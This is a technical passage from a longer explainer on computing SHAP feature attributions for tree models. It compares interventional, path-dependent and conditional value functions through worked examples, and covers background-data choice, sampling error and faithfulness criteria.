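- Only x goes towards the leaf. A mixed row follows only if the split's feature is known.
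- Only r goes towards the leaf. A mixed row follows only if the feature is absent.

A path that tests a feature twice can require it to be both known and absent, and then the leaf contributes nothing either. Otherwise, the path requires p features to be known and q features to be absent. All other features are null players for this leaf. The leaf's value function equals c if the coalition contains all p features and none of the q features, and 0 otherwise.

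This is simple enough to average over orderings by hand. As features join in random order, the output c appears when the last of the p features joins, provided that none of the q features has joined yet. It disappears again when the first of the q features joins. All p come before all q in a fraction p! q!/(p+q)! of the orderings, and within these orderings each of the p features is equally often the last to join and each of the q equally often the first. The leaf therefore pays

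$$+\frac{(p-1)!\,q!}{(p+q)!}\,c\quad\text{to each feature that must be known,}$$

$$-\frac{p!\,(q-1)!}{(p+q)!}\,c\quad\text{to each feature that must be absent.}$$

Laberge and Pequignot derive the same weights from the Shapley formula. Adding one of the p features makes a difference only to the coalition of the other p − 1, and adding one of the q features makes a difference only to the coalition of all p. The sum over exponentially many coalitions therefore reduces to a single term, whose weight depends on the small counts p and q. The first few weights are as follows.

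| Features that must be known (p) | Features that must be absent (q) | Weight for each known feature | Weight for each absent feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | |
| 0 | 1 | | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | |
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/6 | −1/3 |
| 1 | 2 | 1/3 | −1/6 |

When p and q are both positive, neither x nor r reaches the leaf, but some mixture of them does. The leaf's contributions to the features sum to zero, so it moves credit between features without changing the total. The total comes from the leaf that x reaches, where q = 0 and the contributions sum to the leaf's output, and from the leaf that r reaches, where p = 0 and they sum to minus the leaf's output. The total is therefore f(x) − f(r).

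Suppose the middle leaf of Tree A (X1 = 1, X2 = 0) had an output of 4 instead of 0, with x = (1,1) and r = (0,0). Reaching the leaf with output 10 requires both features to be known, so that leaf contributes 5 to each. Reaching the middle leaf requires X1 to be known and X2 to be absent, so it contributes 2 to X1 and −2 to X2. The attributions are 7 and 3, which still add up to 10. X1 gets 2 more points because it now raises the output even without X2.

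### How the two rows descend together

The algorithm sends x and the background row r down the tree together, following only branches that some mixture of the two could take. Checking every leaf for every background row would waste most of the work, because no mixture can reach many of the leaves. On the way down, the algorithm records which features the path has taken from x and which from r. At each split it does one of three things.

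1. If x and r go the same way, it follows that branch and records nothing.
2. If they part on a feature that the path has already taken from one of the rows, it follows that row.
3. If they part on a new feature, it explores both branches. On x's branch it records the feature as taken from x, and on r's branch as taken from r.

The second rule handles repeated features. If age is 70 in x and 30 in r, a path that has taken age from x follows x at every later split on age, because a mixed row has only one age.

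At a leaf, p and q are the numbers of features recorded for x and r, and the algorithm uses them to look up the two weights. Laberge and Pequignot's version then loops over the recorded features and adds each one's contribution. Algorithm 3 avoids this loop by passing the leaf's positive and negative contributions up to the parent node. At each split where x and r take different branches, it adds the positive contributions from x's side and the negative ones from r's side to the total for that split's feature, so the work per node is fixed. It is safer to take the weights from Laberge and Pequignot, because the preprint's pseudocode passes the two counts to its weight function in the wrong order.

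The running example has only four kinds of background row. The explained row is (1,1), and the calculation in Tree A goes as follows.

- **(1,1), 40 rows.** The rows never part. Both features get 0.
- **(0,0), 40 rows.** The rows part on X1 and, on the explained row's branch, again on X2. The leaf with output 10 has p = 2 and q = 0, so it pays 5 to each feature.
- **(1,0), 10 rows.** The rows go the same way on X1 and part on X2. The leaf with output 10 has p = 1, and X2 gets all 10 points.
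- **(0,1), 10 rows.** The rows part on X1 and then agree on X2, so X1 gets all 10 points.

The other two leaves have an output of 0 and pay nothing. Weighted by the row counts, the attribution of X1 is

$$\phi_1=0.4\cdot0+0.4\cdot5+0.1\cdot0+0.1\cdot10=3$$

X2 also gets 3, because the last two kinds of row swap the roles of the features and are equally common. Tree B gives the same four results because its output matches Tree A's on every mixed row, even though it separates the rows in a different order.

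### Cost and sampling error

For one explained row and one background row, the descent visits each node of a tree at most once, so it takes time proportional to the number of leaves L. With T trees and R background rows, explaining one row takes O(TLR). *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* lists a further factor for tree depth, which fits the simpler version with a loop at each leaf. The O(TLR) bound is often loose, because two similar rows take different branches at few splits, so the descent reaches few leaves. If the rows are identical, it reaches only one leaf per tree.

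The factor R is the expensive part, and it is also what controls the accuracy. If the background rows are independent draws from the population, each attribution is the mean of R independent numbers, and its variance is the variance of a single-row attribution divided by R. Merrick and Taly turn this into a 95% confidence interval,

$$\bar\phi_i\pm1.96\,\frac{s_i}{\sqrt R}$$

where sᵢ is the standard deviation of feature i's single-row attributions. The interval needs no extra Shapley calculations, because the algorithm has already computed every number in it.

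For X1 in the running example, the single-row attributions are 0, 5 and 10 with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Their variance is 20 − 3² = 11, so the standard deviation is about 3.3. With 100 rows drawn from a large population that has the same proportions, the interval is 3 ± 0.65. Halving its width takes 400 rows, and narrowing it to ±0.1 takes more than 4,000. The difference between the two features has a standard error of 0.45 at 100 rows, so a gap of half a point between them could easily be sampling error. The path-dependent gap of 3 points in Tree A is far larger than that.

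The preprint used 200 background rows and reported that this gave low variance, but the number needed depends on the model and the row being explained. In one of Merrick and Taly's models, which predicts hourly bicycle rentals, the attribution to the hour of day could be anywhere between −36 and 15 with 100 references.

The attributions add up correctly whichever rows the background sample contains, so checking their sum does not reveal this error. Averaging over thousands of explained rows to get a global ranking does not remove it either, because people usually explain many rows with the same sample. If that sample happens to contain too many (0,1) rows, X1 gets too much credit for every explained (1,1) row.

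The confidence interval can also fail when a rare kind of background row has a large effect on the attribution. Merrick and Taly explain why a model that predicts whether adults earn more than $50,000 gives one person a low score. Relative to the whole dataset, capital gains get an attribution of −0.03. Almost all of this comes from one group of background rows, 4.4% of the data, for which the attribution is −0.70. A random sample of 20 rows would miss this group about 40% of the time. The estimated standard deviation would then be too low and the interval too narrow.

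Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2022), in *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values*, conclude that attributions for nonlinear models should be averaged over many baselines, not computed from a single average baseline. Using the average row as the only background row would avoid sampling, but in the running example that row is (0.5, 0.5). If the splits send values up to 0.5 to the left, both trees treat it as (0,0), and the attributions for (1,1) become 5 and 5 with a base value of 0.

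Replacing the data with a few cluster centres is a milder form of the same shortcut. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, find that using centres from k-means clustering makes attributions more repeatable, but can also move them far from those computed with the full training set. Their experiments use Kernel SHAP and Permutation SHAP, which work with any model and sample the background data in the same way. Drawing a new set of 100 rows often changed which features ranked highest. Some of that instability may come from sampling coalitions, which interventional TreeSHAP does not need to do, so the results do not fully apply to it.

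### The background as a choice of comparison

Before sampling R background rows, someone must choose the population they should represent. Hwang and colleagues treat the background distribution as part of the quantity to be estimated, since a different distribution defines a different value function and so different Shapley values. Using more rows reduces sampling error but does not correct for choosing the wrong population.

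Suppose Tree A scores loan applications. X1 = 1 means the applicant's income is high enough, X2 = 1 means the repayment record is clean, and a score of 10 means approval. An applicant with enough income but a poor record, (1,0), scores 0 and asks why. The tree and the applicant are the same in every row of this table.

| Background data | Base value | Income (X1) | Record (X2) |
|---|---|---|---|
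| All 100 applicants | 4 | 0.5 | −4.5 |
| The 40 approved applicants | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| The 60 rejected applicants | 0 | 0.83 | −0.83 |
| One rejected applicant, (0,1) | 0 | 5 | −5 |

Every line is correct, but each compares the applicant with a different background. Compared with approved applicants, the record accounts for the whole difference, because they all have enough income too. This is probably the explanation the applicant needs. The comparison with all applicants includes 60 people who were also rejected, which more than halves the attribution of the record. The last line compares the applicant with a person who has the same score, so the attributions sum to zero, but they still show that the applicant has the better income and the worse record.

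Merrick and Taly argue that the person asking for an explanation should choose the references deliberately. They cite psychology research which suggests that people explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with a normal one. For example, a student who asks why an essay got a B+ wants a comparison with essays that got an A−, not with the whole class. Merrick and Taly test this on a model of loan defaults, where an applicant with a high income was rejected with a score of 0.28. The number of recently opened accounts was the largest factor whether the references were all applicants (0.10) or only accepted ones (0.11), but using all applicants would have hidden three smaller factors. Credit score, income and the ratio of debt to income each got an attribution of 0.00 in that comparison, but 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03 in the comparison with accepted applicants.

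The choice of background data made more difference in a neural network that Chen, Lundberg and Lee trained to predict death within 15 years. They explained its prediction for a 74-year-old man. When they compared him with the general population, age and sex had large attributions. When they compared him with other older men, sex had none, age had less, and physical activity had much more. They recommend grouping the background data by important traits that people cannot change, such as age and sex, and comparing each person with their own group. This suits a patient who wants to know what to do, but not an auditor looking for sex discrimination, because comparing men only with men always gives sex an attribution of zero, however heavily the model relies on it.

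A background can also consist of rows that rarely occur in real data. For the income model, Merrick and Taly also drew reference values uniformly from each feature's range. Nearly every reference then had a capital gain, although more than 90% of the people in the data have none. The attribution to capital gains was −0.79, compared with −0.03 when the references came from the real data.

Even with a sensible background, averaging can hide large effects. In the bicycle model, the hour of day has a mean attribution of only 3 rentals relative to the full data, but it has the largest attribution of any feature against more than 60% of the individual references. It raises the prediction relative to some hours and lowers it relative to others, so the effects nearly cancel in the mean. The algorithm already computes the attributions for each background row, so it is worth checking their spread before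 calling a feature unimportant.

### Probabilities and losses

Many people want a classifier's attributions in probabilities instead of log-odds. Others want to attribute the loss, which measures how wrong a prediction is, to see which features make the model's errors larger or smaller. Attributing either probabilities or the loss requires applying a nonlinear function h to the ensemble's summed output. *Explainable AI for Trees* uses loss attributions to find the features that degrade a hospital's model over time.

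Cover does not contain enough information to compute the mean probability. Suppose an ensemble has two trees and, with some features absent, each tree outputs 0 for half of its cover and 2 for the other half. The path-dependent value is 1 + 1 = 2 in log-odds. If both trees give the high output to the same rows, the total is 0 for half of the rows and 4 for the rest, and the mean probability is 0.74. If no row gets the high output from both trees, the total is always 2 and the probability is 0.88. Each tree's covers are the same in both cases, because a tree stores no information about the other trees' outputs for the same rows.

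A background row goes through every tree, so this problem does not arise. For any coalition, each mixed row has one total output, which h turns into a probability or a loss. The interventional value of the transformed model is the average of h(f) over the mixed rows, so it is well defined. Computing its Shapley values quickly is still difficult, because h breaks the linearity that lets the algorithm treat trees and leaves separately.

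Independent Tree SHAP gets around this with an approximation. For each background row, it computes the attributions in log-odds and multiplies them all by the same factor:

$$\frac{h(f(x))-h(f(r))}{f(x)-f(r)}$$

The scaled attributions add up to the difference in probability or loss between x and the background row r, and the algorithm averages them over the background rows as before. The scaling has to be done separately for each row because the factor depends on r.

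The scaling preserves the proportions between features, while the exact Shapley values of the probability generally do not. Suppose r has log-odds of −2, and changing to x's values adds 1 for the first feature and 3 for the second, so x has log-odds of 2. The probability rises from 0.12 to 0.88. Scaling divides this rise of 0.76 in the proportion 1 to 3, giving 0.19 and 0.57, while the exact values are 0.15 and 0.61. Chen, Lundberg and Lee extend the scaling rule to chains of models, such as a bank's model that takes a credit score as an input. They acknowledge that the rule gives biased estimates of the true interventional values, and defend it because it is fast.

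For a loss, h also depends on the explained row's true label. If the label in this example is 1, the logarithmic loss falls from 2.13 to 0.13, and scaling gives the two features attributions of −0.5 and −1.5, so both improve the prediction. If the label is 0, both features make the prediction worse, and their attributions are +0.5 and +1.5.

When x and r have the same output, the rule's factor is zero divided by zero. Chen, Lundberg and Lee set it to zero. In the loan example, the comparison between (1,0) and (0,1) would then give 0 to both features, although in the original units income gets 5 and the repayment record gets −5. With a single tree, one can get an exact result by applying h to the leaf outputs before running the algorithm. This is impossible with an ensemble, because no single leaf holds the total output.

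## When the two settings agree and why they come apart

For the row (1,1), Tree A gives X1 an attribution of 4.5 in the path-dependent setting and 3 in the interventional setting. Both settings use the same splits and leaf outputs, and both compute v(S) as a weighted average over the leaves that the explained row's known values allow. They differ only in how they weight those leaves. In this section, the background data are the training rows and cover is a plain row count, so that no other differences affect the comparison.

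### Two weights for one leaf

In the interventional setting, a leaf's weight is the share of background rows that pass every test on absent features along the path to that leaf. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* writes this share as the probability that the absent features fall within the leaf's bounds. It is a joint probability because the same row has to pass all of these tests.

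In the path-dependent setting, a leaf's weight is the product of the cover ratios at the splits on absent features along its path. Each ratio counts only rows that have passed every test above that split, including the tests on known features.

The difference is easier to see with both weights in the same form. Let A_k be the event that a random training row passes the k-th test on the path, counting from the root, and let U be the set of tests on absent features. The chain rule of probability turns the joint probability into a product, so the two weights are

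$$w_{\text{int}}=P\Bigl(\bigcap_{k\in U}A_k\Bigr)=\prod_{k\in U}P\bigl(A_k\mid A_j\text{ for all }j<k\text{ in }U\bigr)$$

$$w_{\text{path}}=\prod_{k\in U}P\bigl(A_k\mid A_j\text{ for all }j<k\bigr)$$

The products have the same number of factors, but each path-dependent factor conditions on all earlier tests, while each interventional factor conditions only on those that test absent features.

The conditional value also has a product of this kind, which Zhou, Chen and Hu (2022) derive in *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* by applying the chain rule to the probability of reaching a leaf given the known values x_S. Tests on known features contribute a factor of 1 if the row passes them. At a test on an absent feature, the correct factor is P(A_k | all earlier tests, X_S = x_S). TreeSHAP instead uses the cover ratio, which does not condition on X_S = x_S.

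| Value | What the factor at a split on an absent feature conditions on |
|---|---|
| Interventional | earlier splits on absent features |
| Path-dependent | all earlier splits |
| Conditional | all earlier splits, and the exact values of all known features |

So the cover ratios contain too much information about the known features to give the interventional value, and too little to give the conditional value. Zhou and colleagues describe this as an assumption that the splitting feature is independent of all the others. *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel, 2021) describes it as a Markov property along the path. The second description is more accurate, since a cover ratio does reflect dependence on the features that the path has already tested.

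### Split order decides which value comes out

In Tree A, v({1}) = 8 comes from the ratio at the X2 split, which is below the split on X1. That ratio, 40/50, is the share of rows with X2 = 1 among those with X1 = 1, so it is a conditional probability. But v({2}) = 5 comes from the ratio at the root, which has no earlier splits to condition on, so that ratio is the share of rows with X1 = 1 in the whole dataset. Tree A therefore combines a conditional expectation for {1} with an interventional one for {2}. Tree B has the splits in the opposite order, so it uses an interventional expectation for {1} and a conditional one for {2}.

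| For the row (1,1) | v({1}) | v({2}) | X1 | X2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree A, path-dependent | 8 | 5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Tree B, path-dependent | 5 | 8 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Either tree, interventional | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Either tree, conditional | 8 | 8 | 3 | 3 |

The last two lines end in the same attributions because X1 and X2 play the same role for this row, so v({1}) = v({2}) under either definition. Neither definition can therefore yield 4.5 and 1.5.

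For the row (1,0), the interventional and conditional attributions differ. The model's output is 0 whenever X2 = 0, so v({2}) = 0 under every definition, and only v({1}) depends on the definition used. The conditional attributions are 2 for X1 and −6 for X2, and the interventional ones are 0.5 and −4.5. In the path-dependent setting, Tree A returns exactly the conditional attributions and Tree B exactly the interventional ones. A user could not tell from the attributions alone which of the two they had.

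*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) gives a similar counterexample. Its dataset has six rows, with (0,0) and (1,1) occurring twice and (0,1) and (1,0) once, and its tree splits on X1 first. When X2 = 0 is known, the conditional expectation weights the outputs for (0,0) and (1,0) by 2/3 and 1/3, but the cover-weighted recursion weights them by 1/2 each. The paper takes the conditional value as the target, so it counts this as an error. But 1/2 and 1/2 are the correct interventional weights, since three of the six rows have X1 = 0. When X1 = 0 is known instead, the recursion weights the outputs for (0,0) and (0,1) by 2/3 and 1/3, which is correct for the conditional value and wrong for the interventional one. So the same tree is a counterexample to reading the path-dependent value as either the conditional or the interventional value. Lundberg and colleagues describe the weights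 as shares of the matching training rows, which is true here only when the known feature is the one at the root.

Whether the path-dependent setting favours the feature at the root depends on how the features are correlated. In Tree A it favours X1 only because the two features are positively correlated. Its attribution to X1 exceeds the interventional one by half the difference between the two values of v({1}), which is (8 − 5)/2 = 1.5. Now suppose that the features usually disagree, with 10 rows each at (0,0) and (1,1) and 40 rows each at (1,0) and (0,1). The path-dependent v({1}) in Tree A is then 2, while the interventional value is still 5. X1, the feature at the root, now gets 3 and X2 gets 6, although the interventional attributions are 4.5 each.

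In an ensemble, some of these shifts can cancel. If half of the trees looked like Tree A and half like Tree B, each feature's average attribution for (1,1) would be 3. But tree-growing algorithms choose the most useful split first, so the same few features probably end up near the root of many trees, and then the shifts add up.

On longer paths, a single weight can mix the two kinds of probability. Suppose a path tests features a, b and c in that order, and only b is known. The ratio at the split on a ignores b, while the ratio at the split on c takes it into account. Writing a, b and c for passing each test, the leaf's path-dependent weight is P(a)·P(c | a, b). The interventional weight would be P(a)·P(c | a). The conditional weight would be P(a | b)·P(c | a, b), if the test result for b captured everything relevant about b's value. The path-dependent weight combines the first factor of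 the interventional weight with the second factor of the conditional weight, and in general it is not the probability of any single event in the data.

Tree A also makes the path-dependent setting look better because its features are only 0 or 1, so a split on X1 reveals its exact value. If X1 were income and the split were at 40,000, the cover below the split would describe everyone who earns more than 40,000, while the conditional value for a person who earns 90,000 should be based only on people who earn about 90,000. So even when all the known features are above all the absent ones in the tree, the path-dependent value is usually only a coarse version of the conditional value.

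Zhou et al. and Amoukou et al. both want the conditional value, so they restore the missing information. Zhou et al. fit a new tree to the model's predictions and train small models at its splits to predict, from the known features, which way a row will go. Amoukou et al. count rows in the data. When all features are categorical, they count only rows that match the known values exactly, which gives the correct v({2}) = 8 in Tree A. Exact matches are rare when features are continuous, so their Leaf estimator counts any row within the leaf's bounds on the known features, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. In Tree A this gives v({2}) = 6.2, which is better than 5 but still too low. The path to the X1 = 0 leaf has no test on X2, so that leaf's weight does not reflect X2 = 1.

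The interventional value needs the opposite correction, which is to remove information about the known features from the ratios.

### When the two settings agree

The two settings agree on any tree that splits on only one feature, even if it does so many times. If the feature is known, both settings follow the explained row to its leaf. If it is absent, the cover ratios along each path cancel, leaving the share of all rows that reach the leaf, which is also the interventional weight. The ratios cannot contain information about another feature because no other feature appears in the tree.

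The two settings agree on a tree with a single split, which is the simplest case. Attributions add up over trees, so the settings also agree on a boosted ensemble of single-split trees, even if the features are strongly correlated. The conditional value generally differs from both, because a known feature can carry information about an absent one that the tree splits on.

Whether the two settings agree depends on how the trees divide up the features, so they can differ even for a model without interactions. Take the function 5·X1 + 5·X2 with the original 100 rows. If one single-split tree computes 5·X1 and another computes 5·X2, each feature gets 2.5 for the row (1,1) in both settings. A single tree can compute the same function by splitting on X1 first and then on X2 on both sides. The interventional attributions are still 2.5 each, but the path-dependent v({1}) is 5 + 0.8·5 = 9 instead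 of 7.5, so X1 gets 3.25 and X2 gets 1.75.

The settings also agree if the features are independent. Suppose each of the four combinations of X1 and X2 has 25 rows. In Tree A, the ratio at the X2 split is now 25/50, the same as the share of rows with X2 = 1 in the whole dataset. Tree B gives the same values, and so does the conditional definition.

| For the row (1,1), 25 rows per combination | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | X1 | X2 |
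|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree A, path-dependent | 2.5 | 5 | 5 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| Tree B, path-dependent | 2.5 | 5 | 5 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| Either tree, interventional | 2.5 | 5 | 5 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| Either tree, conditional | 2.5 | 5 | 5 | 3.75 | 3.75 |

This also holds for larger trees. The formulas for the weights differ only in that the path-dependent factors also condition on tests of known features. If the known features are independent of the absent ones, the extra condition has no effect. This independence must hold for every coalition, so zero correlation between each pair of features is not enough. A ratio deep in a tree can condition on several known features at once, and together they may predict an absent feature that none of them predicts alone.

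For the two settings to agree, only features that appear in the same tree need to be independent. Path-dependent and interventional attributions still match when an ensemble's correlated features never share a tree. They therefore match for ensembles of single-split trees, because each tree uses only one feature.

Filom and colleagues remark in *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* that the path-dependent game becomes the empirical marginal game if the features are independent. For a finite dataset, this is exact only if the row counts factorise, as they do with 25 rows per combination. The counts in real samples almost never do, even when the features are independent in the population. For example, 100 rows from such a population might by chance include 28 at (1,1), 22 at (1,0), 24 at (0,1) and 26 at (0,0). In Tree A, v({1}) is then 10·28/50 = 5.6 in the path-dependent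 setting and 10·52/100 = 5.2 in the interventional one, so X1 gets 3.9 and 3.7 respectively.

These differences shrink as the dataset grows, but the path-dependent estimates are noisier at a given dataset size. The ratio at the X2 split in Tree A comes from only the 50 rows that reach it, while the interventional setting uses all 100 to estimate how common X2 = 1 is. The loss is larger in a deep tree, where a node has about 3% of the training rows left after five even splits. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* found that the path-dependent setting had a larger error even in simulations with uncorrelated features, and attributes this to the smaller effective sample.

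Agreement also depends on the two conditions from the start of the section. If the background data differ from the training rows, the settings can disagree even on a single-split tree, because the base value changes. The same can happen if XGBoost stores sums of hessians as cover.

### A split that changes nothing

Suppose the model's output is 10·X2. X1 is then a null feature, meaning that it never affects the output, but a tree may still split on it. In a random forest, for instance, each split usually considers only a random selection of the features. If the selection at the root leaves out X2, X1 is a good substitute because it agrees with X2 in 80 of the 100 original rows. The tree can then split on X2 in both branches below, so the first split doesn't change any prediction.

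It does make a difference to the path-dependent attributions. For the row (1,1), v(∅) = 5 and v({1,2}) = 10. With X2 known, the output is 10 on both sides of the first split, so v({2}) = 10. With only X1 known, the recursion goes to the X1 = 1 side, where 40 of the 50 rows have X2 = 1, so v({1}) = 8. The attributions are

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(8-5)+\tfrac12(10-10)=1.5,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(10-5)+\tfrac12(10-8)=3.5$$

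In the interventional setting, v({1}) = 5 because setting X1 to 1 does not change the output and half of the background rows have X2 = 1. X1 gets 0 and X2 gets 5.

The position of the redundant split determines whether its feature gets any attribution. If the tree splits on X2 first and then on X1, the ratio at the X2 split comes from the root and contains no information about X1. Knowing X1 then leaves v at 5, and X1 gets 0.

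| Tree that computes 10·X2 | Path-dependent (X1, X2) | Interventional (X1, X2) | Conditional (X1, X2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 first, then X2 on both sides | 1.5, 3.5 | 0, 5 | 1.5, 3.5 |
| X2 first, then X1 on both sides | 0, 5 | 0, 5 | 1.5, 3.5 |
| X2 only | 0, 5 | 0, 5 | 1.5, 3.5 |

In the last line of the table, the tree does not use X1, so both TreeSHAP settings give X1 zero. Only the conditional value gives X1 credit, because X1 = 1 makes X2 = 1 more likely and so raises the expected output. Filom and colleagues prove that a feature the model ignores is a null player in the interventional game for any data distribution, but for the conditional game they also assume that the feature is independent of the others.

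A user could therefore easily misread the attribution of 1.5 for X1. In the path-dependent setting, a non-zero attribution shows that some tree splits on the feature, but not that the feature ever changes a prediction. Whether an explanation should credit such a feature depends on what the explanation is for.

### Two trees that a learner can barely tell apart

In Example 3.1, Filom and colleagues construct two trees that compute the same function, are almost equally good by the usual splitting criteria, and rank the features differently in the path-dependent setting. This example addresses the possible objection that Tree A and Tree B are a contrived pair, because a training algorithm picks the best tree and the user explains only that one.

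The features X1 and X2 both range from −1 to 1, and both trees split them only at 0. The shares of the data and the outputs are as follows.

| Part of the input space | Share of data | Output |
|---|---|---|
| X1 below 0, X2 below 0 | 33% | 2.03 |
| X1 above 0, X2 below 0 | 1% | 2.03 |
| X1 below 0, X2 above 0 | 27% | 1 |
| X1 above 0, X2 above 0 | 39% | 2 |

The first tree, T₁, splits on X2 and then splits the upper half on X1, so it has three leaves. The second, T₂, splits on X1 and then splits both sides on X2, so it has four leaves, two of which output 2.03.

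A regression tree normally chooses the split that leaves the least variance in the outputs. The variance here is 0.203 before any split, 0.1595 after a first split on X2 and 0.1576 after a first split on X1. The last two values are so close that a slightly different sample from the same population could reverse the choice. The two splits also have nearly equal Gini impurity, a common criterion for classification trees.

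For any row with X1 below 0 and X2 above 0, the output is 1. The mean output is 1.740, so the attributions have to add up to −0.740. The formulas in the published version of *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* give the numbers below. The last line also assumes that the data are spread evenly within each of the four parts, because the conditional value depends on exactly where the row is.

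| | v({1}) | v({2}) | X1 | X2 | X1 minus X2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T₁, path-dependent | 1.350 | 1.591 | −0.490 | −0.250 | −0.241 |
| T₂, path-dependent | 1.567 | 1.400 | −0.287 | −0.453 | +0.167 |
| Either tree, interventional | 1.350 | 1.400 | −0.395 | −0.345 | −0.050 |
| Either tree, conditional | 1.567 | 1.591 | −0.382 | −0.358 | −0.024 |

T₁ has the interventional v({1}) and the conditional v({2}), and T₂ has them the other way round. In T₁, X1 does about twice as much as X2 to lower the prediction, while in T₂ X2 does more. The interventional and conditional attributions both put X1 slightly ahead, so T₂ has the order wrong by either standard, and T₁ has the right order but exaggerates the gap. (The paper labels the differences in its table as twice φ₁ − φ₂, but for two features they are equal to φ₁ − φ₂.)

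This reversal affects 27% of the data. In the other three parts, the two trees rank the features in the same order, although the sizes of the attributions still differ. The example therefore does not show that path-dependent rankings are usually unreliable. It does answer the objection about the best tree, because a near-tie in the training criterion can decide which feature ranks as more important.

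### Why more data does not remove the difference

In most trees, the covers do not contain enough information to give the interventional value, even when a very large training set makes them accurate. Filom and colleagues make this precise in their Theorem 3.2. Extending every threshold in a tree across the whole input space produces a grid whose cells are usually smaller than the tree's leaves. The theorem states that the attributions in both TreeSHAP settings are constant within each cell. The interventional attributions are linear combinations of the cell probabilities, while the path-dependent ones are built from ratios of the estimated leaf probabilities. In general, the leaf probabilities do not determine the cell probabilities.

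In Tree A, the leaf for X1 = 0 covers two cells, (0,0) and (0,1), but the tree stores only their total of 50 rows. The interventional v({1}) depends on how common X2 = 1 is in the whole dataset, and therefore on how many of those 50 rows have X2 = 1. Changing that number doesn't change the tree or any of its covers.

| Rows at (0,1), out of the 50 with X1 = 0 | v({1}), path-dependent | v({1}), interventional | X1, path-dependent | X1, interventional |
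|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 4 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 8 | 5 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 40 | 8 | 8 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 50 | 8 | 9 | 4.5 | 5 |

With 40 rows at (0,1), X2 = 1 is equally common on both sides of the first split, so the features are independent and the two settings agree. Across the four datasets, the interventional attribution ranges from 2.5 to 5 while the path-dependent attribution stays the same, so the path-dependent attribution cannot be a reliable estimate of the interventional one.

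CatBoost's trees are an exception, because their covers are enough to calculate the interventional value over the training data. These trees are called oblivious because each level has a single shared split, which makes the leaves coincide with the grid cells. Filom and colleagues use this in a separate algorithm. The path-dependent recursion does not use the covers in that way, so its result still differs from the interventional value. For example, the tree that computes 10·X2 with X1 at the root is oblivious, but the recursion gives X1 an attribution of 1.5 instead of 0. A caption in Filom and colleagues' paper says that path-dependent and marginal Shapley values "are the same" for data points in the same leaf of an oblivious tree. This means that each kind of attribution is constant within a leaf, not that the two kinds are equal.

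Proposition 3.1 in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* covers the case of unlimited data. The proof uses a model that outputs 10 if two features, X1 and X2, are both low or both high, and −5 otherwise. Both are low in 20% of the population, both are high in 60%, and each of the two mixed combinations accounts for 10%. Two trees represent this model, one splitting on X1 first and the other on X2 first. The calculation for a row with both features low is as follows.

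| | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1,2}) | X1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 first, path-dependent | 7 | 5 | −0.5 | 10 | 4.25 |
| X2 first, path-dependent | 7 | −0.5 | 5 | 10 | −1.25 |
| Either tree, interventional | 7 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 10 | 1.5 |

The attribution to X1 changes sign with the order of the splits, so a reader would conclude from the first explanation that X1 raises the prediction and from the second that X1 lowers it.

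In the second part of the proof, the number of rows goes to infinity. By the law of large numbers, each cover ratio approaches the corresponding ratio of probabilities in the population. For the tree with X1 first, the ratio at the X2 split approaches 0.2/0.3, so v({1}) approaches 5 and the attribution approaches 4.25. The interventional attribution in the population is 1.5, so the two differ by 2.75 even with unlimited data.

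The proposition shows only that such distributions and trees exist. Only measurements on real models can show how often they occur and how large the gap usually is. But the proof requires nothing unusual, just two dependent features in the same tree. Both trees in the proof also have a leaf for every grid cell, so the covers contain all the necessary information, and the gap comes entirely from how the recursion combines them.

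## What it means for an attribution to be faithful to the model

In Tree A, the path-dependent setting gives X1 an attribution of 4.5 and the interventional setting gives it 3. Calling either number wrong requires a standard that does not depend on the choice of value function. Shapley's axioms do not provide one, because Shapley values satisfy them for any value function. Researchers have therefore proposed requirements that refer directly to the model's function f.

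### Four requirements

Four of these are useful for comparing the value functions:

- The attributions add up to the prediction minus the base value.
- A null feature gets zero.
- Two models with the same output on every input get the same attributions. This is implementation invariance.
- With enough data, the attributions approach a population quantity whose definition does not mention the structure of the tree.

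| Requirement | Interventional | Conditional | Path-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds up to the prediction | yes | yes | yes |
| Gives null features zero | yes | no | guaranteed only if no tree splits on them |
| Implementation invariance | yes, with the same background data | yes | no |
| Approaches a stated population quantity | yes | yes, with a suitable estimator | no |

All three value functions set v(N) equal to f(x), so their attributions sum to f(x) − v(∅). Requiring this sum rules out very little, because a rule that gave the whole difference to the alphabetically first feature would also satisfy it.

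As the trees that compute 10·X2 showed, only the interventional value always gives null features zero. The conditional value can credit them for what they reveal about other features. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* illustrates this with the function y² and a second feature, x, that the function ignores. One rare row has x = 5 and y = 5, and all other rows have x = 1 and y equal to 1 or 2. The prediction for the rare row is 25, and the mean prediction is about 2.5. Because x = 5 occurs only with y = 5, knowing x reveals y, so the conditional value splits the difference equally and gives each feature 11.25.

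Implementation invariance holds whenever v depends only on f and on the distribution of the data. The path-dependent value also depends on the splits and their covers, which is why it differs between Tree A and Tree B. Path-dependent attributions can be nonzero for null features for the same reason. A feature that no tree splits on always gets zero, and any model that ignores a feature has an equivalent version that never splits on it. If equivalent models got equal path-dependent attributions, null features would therefore get zero.

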